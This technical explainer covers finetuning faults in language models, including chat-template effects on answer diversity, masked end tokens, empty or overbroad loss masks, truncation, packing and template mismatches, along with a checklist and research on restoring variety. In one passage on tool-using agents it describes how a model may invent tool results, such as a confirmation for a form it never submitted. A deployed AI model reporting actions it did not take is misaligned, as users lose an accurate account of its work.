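Adding unformatted text to the training data helped only slightly. Yun and colleagues also tried choosing at random among several chat templates. Compared with a single template, this raised diversity on four tasks and lowered it on five. The researchers suggest that variety didn't improve because all the templates still had role markers and turns. However, they describe the random choice as happening when the model is used, so this isn't a clear test of training on varied templates. The random choice also scored 53% on IFEval, far above the other formats, and the paper doesn't explain why.

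A simpler option is to keep the template and ask for creative answers. In the separate test of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the entropy of news headlines from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the plain prompt's 1.68. It also gave more varied travel recommendations than the plain prompt. But it barely helped with stories, and the entropy of book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95. The researchers conclude that explicitly asking for creativity is not enough, which is true for stories but not for the news headlines they use as an example.

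Peeperkorn and colleagues keep the template and combine the finetuned model's token probabilities with the base model's. With equal weights, the combined probability of a token is proportional to

√(p_finetuned × p_base)

If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% in the finetuned model but 50% each in the base model, the combination gives them 75% and 25%. The method considers only the most likely tokens that together make up at least 95% of the finetuned model's probability, so it can't restore an alternative if one token has 96%. The method increased story variety for four of the five models without reducing measured quality, but it requires running both the base and finetuned models.

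### Evidence from newer models

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) partly replicated the effect on fourteen newer models. Each model wrote 50 metaphors about time with the chat template and 50 without it. With the template, most compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also used mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. The comparison uses only one prompt and a plot of the embeddings, with no diversity score or measure of quality.

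Another drawback of leaving out the template is that models can get stuck repeating a phrase. In their main experiment, the researchers gave sixteen models short, neutral openings such as "Actually," and let them continue freely. The models got stuck in 6.8% of the outputs, with rates ranging from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. Open-ended openings like these probably cause more repetition than a specific request would.

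No one appears to have fully replicated the nine-task comparison on 2026 models, or published a test of whether training with varied chat templates makes answers more diverse. The nearest experiments vary the wording of tasks instead. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), training with more wordings per dataset made performance less dependent on how a prompt was phrased, though each added wording helped less than the last. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes a similar method for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. Varied instructions made up 75% of the prompts, and differences in accuracy between phrasings fell by about half. Both results concern how much a model's performance changes across phrasings, not how much its answers to one prompt vary.

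## Models that do not stop or learn the wrong text: end tokens and loss masks

Formatting errors can make a finetuned model ramble or write the wrong text even when its training data is good. Typically, the model answers correctly and then keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, sometimes adding the user's next question and answering that too. One common cause is a line of setup code that makes the end token also serve as the padding token.

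### How the end token drops out of the loss

Many base models have an end token but no padding token, so developers often use the end token for padding too. This causes trouble in the data collator, the part of the training program that pads examples to equal length, groups them into a batch and prepares their labels. A label is the token the model should predict at a given position, and a label of −100 excludes that position from the loss.

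A widely used collator in Hugging Face's Transformers library copies the input tokens as labels, then replaces every label that matches the padding token with −100. If the padding token is also the end token, this also masks the real end token after the answer. The table shows the result for a short exchange in which the developer wants to train only on the reply.

| Token | Correct label | Faulty label |
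|---|---|---|
| turn-opening marker | −100 | −100 |
| user | −100 | −100 |
| Capital | −100 | −100 |
| of | −100 | −100 |
| France | −100 | −100 |
| ? | −100 | −100 |
| end token | −100 | −100 |
| turn-opening marker | −100 | −100 |
| assistant | −100 | −100 |
| Paris | Paris | Paris |
| . | . | . |
| end token | end token | −100 |
| end token, as padding | −100 | −100 |
| end token, as padding | −100 | −100 |

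Masking the end token from the loss changes only one label. The model still receives the token as input but never has to predict it, so finetuning doesn't train it to stop. If the end token has a 1% chance of appearing after each sentence, about 90% of answers will run on for at least ten more sentences.

The error can lower the reported loss. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, the period 0.9 and the end token 0.01. The average loss is 1.64 with the correct labels but 0.16 with the faulty ones, because the faulty labels leave out the token that the model predicts worst. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user finetuned a small version of GPT-2 on texts followed by end tokens. The loss fell steadily, but the model always generated text up to the maximum length. A later post traced the problem to the collator.

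When a model does not stop after its answer, what it writes next depends on its earlier training. Base models tend to follow one question with another, so a new question is likely. If the loss also covers the user's turns, finetuning itself teaches the model to write them.

A model with this error can still stop properly. In *PAD token set to EOS*, a Hugging Face post, PereLluis13 points out that one model's training recipe reused the end token as padding, yet the model still seemed able to end its turns. It may have learned to stop before the faulty finetuning began. The faulty labels don't train a model to stop, but they don't strongly discourage it either, because the end token is already improbable in the middle of an answer. A model that already stopped properly could therefore pass a quick test despite the error.

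### Fixing the labels and checking the result

The simplest repair is to use a separate padding token, either an unused one from the vocabulary or a new one, which usually requires enlarging the model's token embedding table. The other option is a collator that identifies padding by its position, not its token, and ignores it. In *Why does the falcon QLoRA tutorial code use eos_token as pad_token?*, a forum contributor offers a collator that trains on the first end token and ignores the rest. This works for text with only one real end token, but in the table above, the first end token closes the user's turn, so the collator would ignore any real end token after it.

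Changing the padding token at generation time doesn't repair what the model learned from faulty labels. In *Fine tuned Llama3 doesn't stop generating tokens when it should*, a user described a model that gave the right answer and then continued with random text. Someone suggested setting the padding token for generation, but the user had already done so. No one in the thread identified the cause, but the training code limited examples to 256 tokens, which could have cut the end markers off longer ones.

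Hugging Face's advice on the shared token has varied. A guide in its *Transformers documentation* recommended using the end token as padding. The guide joined plain texts into long blocks, so it was not about teaching a model when to end a reply, but developers can easily copy the same line into code for conversations. TRL, the company's library for finetuning language models, includes the SFT Trainer. An older version of the *TRL documentation* said the padding and end tokens should differ because the model might otherwise fail to predict the end token.

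The behavior still depends on the library:

- *Transformers 5.12.0:* According to Hugging Face's *Data Collator* page, the language-modeling collator still copies the inputs and ignores padding tokens, so sharing the end token remains risky.
- *TRL 1.12.0 (September 2026):* The trainer uses the end token as padding if the developer hasn't set another. Hugging Face describes it as ignoring padding positions, so the real end token should still count.
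- *torchtune 0.5:* This library from PyTorch pads the labels separately with −100, so the choice of padding token doesn't matter.

Transformers and TRL both have a class called DataCollatorForLanguageModeling, so a developer who passes the Transformers version to TRL's trainer can reintroduce the error.

To check the fix, a developer should inspect a batch after the collator has processed it. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, recommends printing four aligned rows: the positions, the tokens, their labels and whether each position counts in the loss. The first and last words of the reply and the end token should all count. After a short training run, the model should give the end token a high probability at the end of a complete reference answer, and few of its own answers should reach the length limit.

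### When the loss mask is empty

To train only on the assistant's turns, the program has to identify which tokens belong to them. TRL's assistant-only option relies on instructions in the chat template that mark where the assistant's text begins and ends. These instructions don't appear in the conversation itself. If the template lacks them, the mask may select no tokens.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) documents this problem with Qwen3.5. Depending on the version, TRL either stops with an error or continues with an all-zero assistant mask. The second case is more dangerous because the run finishes but the model learns nothing.

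Verma writes that the loss curve can still look plausible. Training can't lower a loss computed over no tokens, and Raschka notes that in some implementations this loss is undefined. However, TRL's trainer filters undefined values out of its log by default, which could hide the problem. The likely symptom is a model that answers just as it did before finetuning.

Verma fixes this with a two-line edit that adds the missing instructions to the template, then checks that the mask contains at least one nonzero value. The check should cover each example, because one good example can hide several with empty masks in the same batch. According to Verma, the Qwen team rejected proposals to add the instructions to its official template because it thinks the training library should handle masking.

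Later versions of TRL handle more of this automatically. In version 0.20.0, assistant-only loss worked only with templates that already contained the required instructions, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. The *Chat template utilities* page for version 1.7.0 lists corrected templates for many model families, including Qwen3.5. In version 1.12.0, the trainer substitutes a corrected template for known families when the developer turns on assistant-only loss.

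Even so, the option can fail for a template on that list. The 2026 forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* describes a separate check that blocked assistant-only training for models that accept images. It affected Qwen3.5 even when the training data was all text. This error is inconvenient but much safer than an empty mask.

### When the mask covers too much

The opposite error is to train on the whole conversation by accident. In May 2026, a user posted a printout of training labels in the forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*. None of the 61 labels was −100. The first 34 were for the text before the reply, which consisted of the system message, the user's question and the turn markers.

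An AI model first recommended a collator that TRL no longer includes, then a setting that works only when each example is split into a prompt and a completion. The user's examples were whole conversations, so the fixes suggested in the thread are to split each one or turn on assistant-only loss. According to the thread, a custom formatting function can undo the split by joining the prompt and reply into a single string.

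When the loss includes the prompt, a long prompt can account for most of it. In Raschka's example, a request has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 50, so about 95% of the loss comes from the request. Training then mostly teaches the model to reproduce instructions and questions. The model may write role names, repeat the system message or continue the conversation as the user.

Some developers include prompts in the loss on purpose. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Huerta-Enochian and Ko, 2024) found that giving prompt tokens a small weight helped when the training answers were short, and that developers could safely leave prompts out when the answers were longer. Using a small weight is different from weighting every token in a long prompt as heavily as an answer token.

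For models that use tools, the mask also has to exclude tool results, which can appear in training examples alongside the model's own text. Verma recommends training on the agent's reasoning, tool requests and final answer, but not on text from users, tools or web pages. A model trained to predict tool results may invent them instead of calling the tool, for example by writing a confirmation page for a form it never submitted. Verma gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is the same as with user questions.

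Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive*, found a less obvious masking error while training a shopping agent based on Qwen3-4B. In a practice run, the mask from TRL's older collator extended past the end of the assistant's turn, and the program raised no error. They attribute this to Qwen3's template, which they say removes the closing marker from every assistant turn except the last.

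Hugging Face also documents that Qwen3's original template drops the reasoning tags from an assistant's message when a tool result follows it. A mask based on the message's earlier form could then select the wrong tokens. TRL's corrected template keeps the message unchanged.

Bansal and colleagues replaced the collator with another masking tool. Before each reinforcement learning update, they also check that the tokens the mask selects decode to valid assistant text. This catches errors that counting tokens would miss, because a mask can select the right number of tokens in the wrong places.

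The labels can also be off by one position. Many libraries shift the labels so that each position's target is the next token. If the developer also shifts them by hand, the model learns to predict the token after the next one. Raschka warns that an extra shift can also drop the first token of the reply from the loss.

### Missing or mismatched turn markers

A model can learn to end its turn correctly and still appear not to stop. This happens when the chat template closes turns with one marker but the generation software is set to stop at a different one. The software continues past the model's correct marker, and the most likely next text is a new user turn.

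Developers should set the end token by hand for some base models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B. TRL's function for copying a chat template from another model updates the end token automatically in both the tokenizer and the model.

Inspecting the raw output with special tokens visible helps distinguish a mismatch from the padding error. If the turn-closing marker appears after the answer and more text follows, adding that marker to the software's stop tokens fixes the problem without retraining. If the marker never appears, the training examples may lack it or the labels may mask it, and correcting either fault requires further training.

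Documentation can make the choice of end marker confusing. In *Why is EOS token added at the end of chat template?*, a model's developers explained that they had removed the general end-of-text symbol from the template because they had intended that symbol for finetuning. A user then asked which marker to train with, since the model's page gave a different one for generation. For a chat model, the safest choice is the marker that ends its replies in use.

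A model can also continue the user's message if the prompt lacks the opening of the assistant's turn, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide. Turning on the template's generation-prompt option when requesting an answer fixes this, but the option should stay off when preparing training examples that already contain one.

### Doubled start tokens

Some models use a special token to mark the beginning of the text. The chat template usually inserts it, but if the developer converts the conversation to text and then tokenizes it separately, the tokenizer may add a second copy. The model then trains on sequences with two start tokens but may receive only one in use, or the other way around.

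Hugging Face warns that duplicated special tokens hurt performance but doesn't measure the effect. Raschka lists empty answers and unusual continuations as possible symptoms. The printed prompt can look almost normal, so the developer should check the first few token IDs. Applying the template and tokenizing in one step avoids the duplication. If the steps are separate, the developer should set the tokenizer not to add special tokens.

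### Examples cut off before their end

Training programs limit the length of examples to save memory. In TRL 1.12.0, the default limit is 1,024 tokens, and the trainer cuts longer examples from the end. This removes the end token and the last part of the answer.

If a prompt has 900 tokens and its answer has 300, a trainer with a 1,024-token limit keeps the prompt and only the first 124 tokens of the answer. Those tokens are still useful for training, but the end token is cut off, so the example no longer teaches the model when to stop. If the prompt alone has 1,100 tokens, the whole answer is cut off. When the loss covers only answers, this also produces an empty mask, and the model learns nothing from the example.

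If only the long examples lost their end tokens, the model may stop properly after short answers but run on after long ones, whereas with the padding error, every example loses its end token. An answer that breaks off mid-sentence is a different problem, usually caused by a limit on generated tokens.

To find truncated examples, a developer can count how many exceed the limit and check whether each sequence still contains its final end token. Raising the limit, shortening the prompts or leaving out the longest examples fixes the problem. Bansal and colleagues set the limit at 14,336 tokens and rejected longer records before training because the trainer would have cut them without warning. At TRL's default limit, a 14,336-token record would lose 93% of its tokens.

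### Packed examples that can read one another

Packing saves computation by putting several short examples into one sequence. A model normally attends to everything earlier in the sequence, so the training code has to block attention between examples. If a 300-token example follows a 500-token one without this block, all 300 of its tokens can attend to an unrelated conversation.

When attention crosses the boundary between training examples, the model may learn to use irrelevant earlier text, or it may learn less well from examples with misleading context. This fault is hard to see in the loss curve or in individual answers, and inspecting the labels won't reveal it because they can still be correct.

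One safeguard is to restart the position numbers for each example. A copy of TRL's tests from 2025 on Hugging Face packs a three-token example with a two-token one and numbers their positions 0, 1, 2, 0, 1. The attention code must also use these numbers to separate the examples. Transformers has a collator that joins a batch into one sequence, and Hugging Face tells users to make sure their attention code can handle the joined sequence. This collator also puts the label −100 between examples, so that the model isn't trained to predict the start of one example from the end of the previous one.

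In TRL 1.12.0, the default packing method turns on padding-free mode, which officially supports only FlashAttention 2 and 3. The default method cuts off text that doesn't fit. The alternative "wrapped" method can split an example in the middle, so it may separate an answer from its question.

Developers can test whether packed examples are isolated by changing the first example in a sequence and recalculating the token probabilities for the second. These should stay the same except for rounding differences. If they change noticeably, the developer should switch to an attention implementation that supports packing or turn packing off.

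### Telling these faults from mode collapse

A model with any of these faults may have been trained on varied data. To test for mode collapse separately, a developer can sample many responses to one prompt, cut each where the first answer ends, and then measure variety. A model that produces twenty different jokes for twenty requests, but follows each with an invented user turn, has a stopping problem. If it stops cleanly after the same coffee joke every time, the end token is probably fine.

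Measuring variety across the full outputs could be misleading. Random text after the answer makes repeated jokes seem more varied, and the same invented question after every joke makes different jokes seem more alike.

Copied prompts can also look like templated output. If a model keeps repeating a sentence, the developer should search for it separately in the training prompts and replies. If the sentence is common only in the prompts, this suggests that the loss mask wrongly includes prompt tokens. If it is common in the replies, the data mix is the more likely cause. If the original model already overused the sentence and the new training data doesn't contain it, the developer should check for an empty loss mask before concluding that finetuning failed to remove the habit.

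## Amazon's audit of 61 training faults: finding formatting errors before they do harm

People often discover a wrong loss mask or chat template only after training, when the model rambles or scores lower than expected. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a system that Amazon uses to find such faults before a long run begins. In September and October 2026 they applied it to five newly released models and three training frameworks, the software packages that run finetuning across many processors. A coding agent chose and ran the checks, fixed rules decided whether each one passed, and a human reviewer confirmed every problem. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent, meaning that the run continued without an error and the loss still fell.

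In 12 of the 61 cases, the tokens or the loss mask differed from the official release. Eleven of these were silent, more than in any other group. The other groups involved sequence length, layers that fail under certain settings, lost optimizer updates, resuming from a saved state, converting model files, and jobs that hang across several machines.

Checks that compare one part of training with a trusted reference found all 11 silent formatting problems first. These checks had an advantage because most of the problems turned up before training started, but full training runs would probably have missed many of them anyway. At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed their convergence checks, which included training for 100 steps on each of three datasets. The convergence checks tested only whether the run followed its recipe and stayed stable, so passing them is weak evidence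 about the answers the model would give.

The audit covered new models that the frameworks had only recently begun to support, and it counted a cause twice if it appeared in two frameworks, so the figure of 61 isn't an error rate for finetuning in general. Wen and colleagues also don't report how much each formatting problem harmed the finished model.

### Why a falling loss proves little

If the labels are wrong, training makes the model better at predicting wrong labels, and the loss falls just as it would in a correct run.

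The loss value may not reveal a masked end token either. Suppose an answer has 199 tokens of text with an average loss of 0.9, and the model gives the end token a probability of 1%, which is a loss of 4.6. If the mask leaves out the end token, the model isn't taught to stop, but the average loss only changes from 0.92 to 0.90, which would be easy to miss on a noisy training curve.

Even a very large error can pass convergence checks. When one framework loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it swapped the rows and columns of some of the weight matrices. The matrices were square, so their dimensions still matched. Training should have started at a loss of 1.48 but started at 17.08, which is worse than the loss of about 12.2 from guessing evenly among the model's roughly 200,000 tokens. The starting loss would have revealed the error, but the loss then fell, and the run passed because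 the checks tested only for stability.

Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, measured the effect of a formatting error by finetuning the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two independently written training programs. One program at first used a generic chat layout instead of Qwen3's own, and its loss on held-out medical questions was 5.8% higher than the other program's. Correcting the layout changed the loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic errors. Every training metric had looked healthy, so a team with only one program could have missed the error.

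Tran and Dang recommend first comparing the untrained model's loss in both programs, because this takes only minutes. But they report that this check missed the layout error, which they found by comparing the tokens. They reconstructed which check caught which fault from their development records. They also studied only one small model, so the factor of 500 may not hold elsewhere.

### How GLM models lose their stop signal

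One of the silent problems affected GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The loss mask left out the token that ends a reply, so finetuning did not train the model to stop.

Wen and colleagues don't explain how this happened, but the design of earlier GLM models makes the mistake easy to make. In GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, a reply has no closing marker, and the model stops by producing the marker that opens the next turn, such as the user's. The template treats that marker as part of the next message, so a mask that covers exactly the assistant's turns leaves out the stop signal.

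This fault can look like repetition. *feat(glm): make next-message role marker trainable after assistant turns* (hallerite, 2026) describes a finetuned GLM-Air model that made two attempts at each of 500 software problems. It called more than one tool in 26% of its turns, and some turns contained between 50 and 283 calls. The model had not learned to stop after a tool call, and the most likely continuation was another call.

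The model solved 25% of the problems. Failed attempts tended to have larger bursts of calls than successful ones, but harder problems could explain both the failures and the larger bursts. The fix leaves the text unchanged and includes the next turn's opening marker in the loss when that marker follows a reply. hallerite planned to retrain the model with the corrected mask but reports no results, so the size of the fault's effect is unknown.

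### Comparing every conversation with a reference

Plumbline's data check would catch a missing end token before training. It works as follows:

1. The framework's own code converts each test conversation into tokens and labels. This needs only an ordinary processor.
2. Separate code renders the same conversation with the official chat template and splits it into tokens with the official tokenizer.
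3. The separate code also produces reference labels, in which the loss covers the text the model is supposed to generate.
4. The conversation passes only if every token and every label matches the reference. If the comparison can't finish, the result is inconclusive, not a pass.

The test data includes general chat, written reasoning and questions about long documents, because a framework may handle an ordinary question correctly but mishandle a reasoning block.

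An exact match is necessary because a serious fault can be very small. If the mask omits the end token of a 200-token answer, 99.5% of that answer's labels are still correct. Checking every conversation also matters because a small sample can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects 1% of conversations, a random sample of five has a 5% chance of including an affected conversation, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance.

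The result is only as reliable as the reference. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) warns that official templates are often "wrong" and need deliberate repairs. Some delete the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The template also doesn't determine which tokens should count in the loss. If both the framework and the reference code assigned GLM's stop signal to the next message, their labels would match but be wrong.

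Some of Plumbline's other checks have no reference yet. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation at the versions tested, so Wen and colleagues could not check its layers this way.

The data check also doesn't assess the content of the conversations. A training set full of one-word answers, stock refusals or mentions of goblins would pass if it were formatted correctly.

### Keeping training and deployment the same

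A model trained on correctly formatted data can still receive a different format in use. The guide *Tokenization Gotchas* gives an example with a chat model based on Mistral-7B. The training tool tokenized "Ok" and a newline, then added the marker that opens the next turn, producing the token IDs 6504, 13 and 32001. A server joined the same text into one string before tokenizing it. The tokenizer then dropped the newline (token 13), leaving only 6504 and 32001.

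The two prompts look identical when printed as text before tokenization. Converting the server's tokens back into text reveals the missing newline, so the guide recommends doing this just before the prompt enters the model. In another example, an opening bracket becomes token 518 in one program and 29961 in another, and the only visible difference is a space, so comparing token IDs is safer than looking for spaces.

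Reinforcement learning can introduce further mismatches, because the model's output becomes part of the prompt for its next turn. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company guarded against this when training two coding models. The training program keeps the exact tokens the model produced, so it doesn't need to convert them to text and back. After every generation step, it also renders the conversation so far with the deployment template and requires the result to exactly match the text the model saw and wrote during training.

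Poolside warns that even a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a deployed model, though it gives no measurements. The safeguard runs throughout training, so it also catches mismatches that appear only after several turns or an unusual tool result.

According to the report, this removes the risk of a mismatch in deployment, but the check can miss some mismatches. It compares text, so it doesn't detect different token sequences that produce the same text. It also inserts the model's earlier replies unchanged, whereas a deployed system may first convert them into structured data. In an example from Prime Intellect, a model wrote "false" in a tool call, the server's software converted it to a Python value, and the template wrote it as "False" in the next prompt.

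Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) offers a twelve-line test for templates used with tools. The test renders a conversation that ends in a tool call, then adds a tool result and renders it again. The second token sequence should begin with exactly the first. Of 19 model families, 18 passed without changes. Qwen3 failed because its reasoning tags disappeared, and a one-line edit fixed this.

### A checking procedure for a small team

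A small team can check for most of these formatting faults without a system like Plumbline. The first four steps below require no training run. A good test batch includes a conversation with several turns, a long example and, if the data contains them, examples with reasoning and tool calls.

1. Decode one batch after the training program has padded and grouped the examples. Print each token with its ID, and leave the special markers visible. Compare the result with the original conversations and the official template. For the examples in the batch, this rules out missing text, doubled start tokens, answers cut off at the length limit and a wrong chat layout. It doesn't show which tokens the model will learn to produce.

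2. Mark the tokens that count in the loss. The AI company Thinking Machines does this in its documentation by showing prompt tokens in green and trained tokens in red. The assistant's text and tool calls should be red, and the user's messages and tool results green. This rules out an empty mask and training on the wrong speaker. Verma estimates that looking at one example takes thirty seconds and can prevent errors that cost days. A program should then apply the same rules to the whole dataset.

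3. Confirm that the token that ends a reply in use is among the trained tokens. It should count after every reply that the model is meant to learn, including those in the middle of a conversation. In the GLM-Air case, the training program added an end token after the last reply only, so a test with a single question and answer would have looked correct. Counting helps here. If 1,000 conversations have three replies each, there should be 3,000 trained stop signals, and the GLM-Air fault would leave only 1,000. For models of this kind, the rule that user turns never count in the loss needs an exception for the opening marker. This step rules out a mask that omits the stop signal, whatever the cause.

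4. Compare the training example with the serving prompt. Send the same conversation, up to the start of a reply, through the software that will run the model, and record the token IDs just before they enter the model. They should match the IDs in the training example up to the first trained token. This rules out missing newlines, a different system message and a wrong layout in deployment. Reasoning settings need particular attention, since Qwen3's template can begin a reply with an empty reasoning block. If the template deliberately changes earlier turns, the team has to decide which version the model should learn from.

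5. Overfit a few examples. Train a disposable copy of the model on ten or twenty conversations until its loss is close to zero. If the loss won't fall that far, the weights may not be updating properly, the learning rate may be unsuitable or identical prompts may have conflicting answers. Wen and colleagues found a case in which 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same, because the number format was too coarse to record small updates. The loss looked normal in that run. Overfitting shows that the model can learn the labels, but it can memorize wrong labels just as easily, so this step can't replace the earlier ones.

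6. Sample from the overfitted model in the serving software, using the training prompts. With greedy decoding, it should reproduce the answers and then stop. This rules out major errors in saving, converting and loading the model, as well as a stop token that the serving software doesn't recognize. For a model with tools, the software should also be able to read and execute the tool calls. Verma notes that if the team trained a small set of added weights (an adapter), it may need to merge them into the model before serving.

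A smaller fault may not show up in sampled text, so the team should also measure the loss on the memorized answers in the serving software. Resolve AI, a company that makes AI tools for software operations, trained a model until it reproduced every example word for word. The loss was about 0.0001 in training but about 0.03 on the same data in the serving software. For a 100-token answer, a loss of 0.0001 per token means a 99% chance of reproducing the whole answer at temperature 1, while a loss of 0.03 means a 5% chance. Greedy decoding could still give the right answer in both cases.

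## Restoring variety: finetuning on many good answers

A training set can pass every formatting check and still contain only one way of answering each request. The natural remedy is to finetune on several good answers per prompt, but the number needed depends on the request. Ten people asked the color of a stop sign would all say red, so a model that always gives that answer doesn't need fixing. Most diversity scores measure how similar a model's answers are without accounting for how much variety is appropriate for the request.

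### Variety relative to a target

Skobelev, Fithian and Han address this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, published in September 2026. They compare a model with the population of answers it is supposed to imitate, which they call the target. Their measure starts from the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If answer a has probability p(a), this collision probability is

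C(p) = Σ p(a)²

(The Slop Ratio for characters' names estimates the same quantity from a sample.) Dividing 1 by C(p) gives the number of equally likely answers that would match as often. If q is the model's distribution and p the target's, the collision ratio is

R = C(q) / C(p)

At R = 1, the model is as varied as the target. Above 1, it repeats itself too much, and at R = 2 it has half as many effective choices as the target. Below 1, the model is over-dispersed, meaning it spreads its answers more widely than the target does. Long answers almost never match exactly, so for those the researchers score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 instead of checking for a match, then average the scores.

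The ratio R doesn't measure which answers the model chooses most often. If people choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, and the model does the reverse, R is still 1. Using R therefore requires a second check on whether the probabilities fall on the right answers.

### One teacher or ten writers

Suppose a prompt asks what to cook for a friend tonight. In one training set, a single teacher model answers ten times, suggesting lasagna seven times, roast chicken twice and curry once. In another, ten people answer once each. Two suggest lasagna, and the other eight each suggest a different dish. Before finetuning, the model is equally likely to suggest any of four dishes.

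| Source of answers | C | Effective number of dishes |
|---|---|---|
| Model before finetuning | 0.25 | 4 |
| One teacher, ten answers | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Ten writers, one answer each | 0.12 | 8.3 |

A model that learned these frequencies would lose half its variety if trained on the teacher's answers and double it if trained on the writers' answers, even though the loss, the prompt and the number of examples are the same. The model trained on the teacher's answers would reproduce the teacher's frequencies exactly, so its R would be 1 measured against the teacher, but 4.5 measured against the ten writers.

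This is why SFT can narrow outputs in some studies and widen them in others. Alpaca pairs each instruction with a single demonstration, and Olmo 3 Think imitated two teacher models that write alike, so neither training set had much variety for a given prompt. Those studies also compared the finetuned model with its base model, while Skobelev and colleagues compared theirs with the answers it should give. Skobelev and colleagues also started from models already tuned to follow instructions, which had probably lost much of their original variety that varied data could then restore.

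### Why a small training set can distort variety

Varied data doesn't guarantee a varied model if there is too little of it. Skobelev and colleagues show this by imagining that a developer repeats the finetuning many times with fresh samples from the same target. The average ratio is then

average R = 1 + (variance + squared bias + alignment) / C(p)

Variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ between runs. Bias, b, is their average minus the target, and squared bias is the sum of its squares. Neither variance nor squared bias can be negative, so both can only increase repetition. The alignment term, 2 Σ p(a) b(a), can be positive or negative.

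If people choose two answers equally often, C(p) = 0.5. If half of the training runs then end at 80/20 and the other half at 20/80, the average is right, but each model varies its answers too little. Its collision probability is 0.68 and its R is 1.36, and all of the excess comes from variance between runs.

Over-dispersion arises when a model starts out with its probability spread too evenly across answers. If the target is 90/10 and the model still answers 50/50, C(q) is 0.5 and C(p) is 0.82, so R is 0.61. Here the alignment term is negative and larger in magnitude than the squared bias.

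To measure the three terms, the researchers built two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small transformers on each, 100 at each of 100 dataset sizes. In one language, the models started from random weights. Their outputs were too varied after the smallest training sets and too uniform at most of the larger sizes. In the other, the researchers had first trained the models to favor 32 common tokens. These models' collision probability started at about 5.2 times the target's and was still 4.5 times the target's after 500 training sequences. In both languages, more data brought the models closer to the target.

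A short proof limits how wrong the variety can be:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

The KL divergence here is the amount by which the model's average loss on fresh target answers exceeds the lowest possible loss. If the excess is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This bound is useful for one-token answers but quickly becomes uninformative as answers get longer, because the excess adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a total excess of 2, which gives a bound of 1.4, while two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

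### Survey answers

The main test used three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES) from the United States, and the World Values Survey (WVS) for 22 countries. Each prompt described a demographic group by traits such as age, sex, region and education, then asked one survey question with lettered options. The training answers came from individual respondents, so the same prompt could appear many times with different answers. This is the ten-writers case on a large scale, with 473 questions and between 1.5 and 4.7 million training examples per survey.

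The table gives the median R before finetuning, over all combinations of question and group with at least 60 respondents.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

After finetuning on all the data, every one of the twelve medians was between 0.99 and 1.02. Most of this improvement came early, and beyond about 3,000 examples each median stayed within 10% of 1. But very small training sets could do harm. The smaller Qwen model's ratio rose to 2.22 on the GSS at one of the smaller dataset sizes, though the model had almost the right variety before finetuning.

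The models also learned which answers people give. To match the survey responses, a typical model would have had to move 32% to 76% of its probability to other options before finetuning, and 6% to 11% afterwards. The ratios were nearly as good, at 1.01 to 1.05, against respondents whose answers weren't in the training data. But those respondents answered the same questions as the people in the training data, so the result doesn't show that a model would give suitably varied answers to a new question.

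### Programs that are too varied

The second test with human data used CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming contests. The same four models wrote 32 Python programs for each problem, before and after finetuning on solutions that the contest judges had accepted. The researchers converted each program into a syntax tree, T, and counted the smallest number of changes, d, that turns one tree into another. The similarity of two programs is

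1 − d / (|T| + |T′|)

where |T| is the number of nodes in the tree. In one example, two solutions had 34 nodes each and differed by two changes, which gives a similarity of 0.97.

Before finetuning, the two Gemma models were too uniform, with median ratios of 1.04 and 1.64, and the two Qwen models were too varied, with 0.74 and 0.84. Finetuning moved all four closer to 1. The Gemma models both ended at 0.97, and the Qwen models at 0.92 and 1.00. The Gemma model that started at 1.04 barely improved, going from slightly too uniform to slightly too varied.

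The evidence that the Qwen models are over-dispersed is weaker than it looks. The comparison included every model-written program that Python could parse, whether or not it solved the problem, while the human programs were all correct. Programs can be wrong in many ways, so some of the extra variety may consist of mistakes. Only 43% of one Qwen model's original programs and 14% of the other's could be parsed. The larger model also wrote out its reasoning by default, while the others did not.

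### Carrying variety over to new prompts

Nobody can collect many answers to every prompt users might send, so varied training data is much more valuable if it also makes the model's answers more varied on prompts outside the training set. Three other studies give evidence on whether it does.

Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, taught models to make random choices. Before finetuning, Gemma 7B gave 40% of its probability to "Anya" when asked for a random English first name. The researchers finetuned it and two other models on 200 names drawn from US birth records. Each of the three models then produced 442 to 490 different names in 1,000 attempts, compared with 129 to 225 before finetuning, and most of their answers were names not in the training data. A sample of 1,000 names from the birth records contained 714 different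 names.

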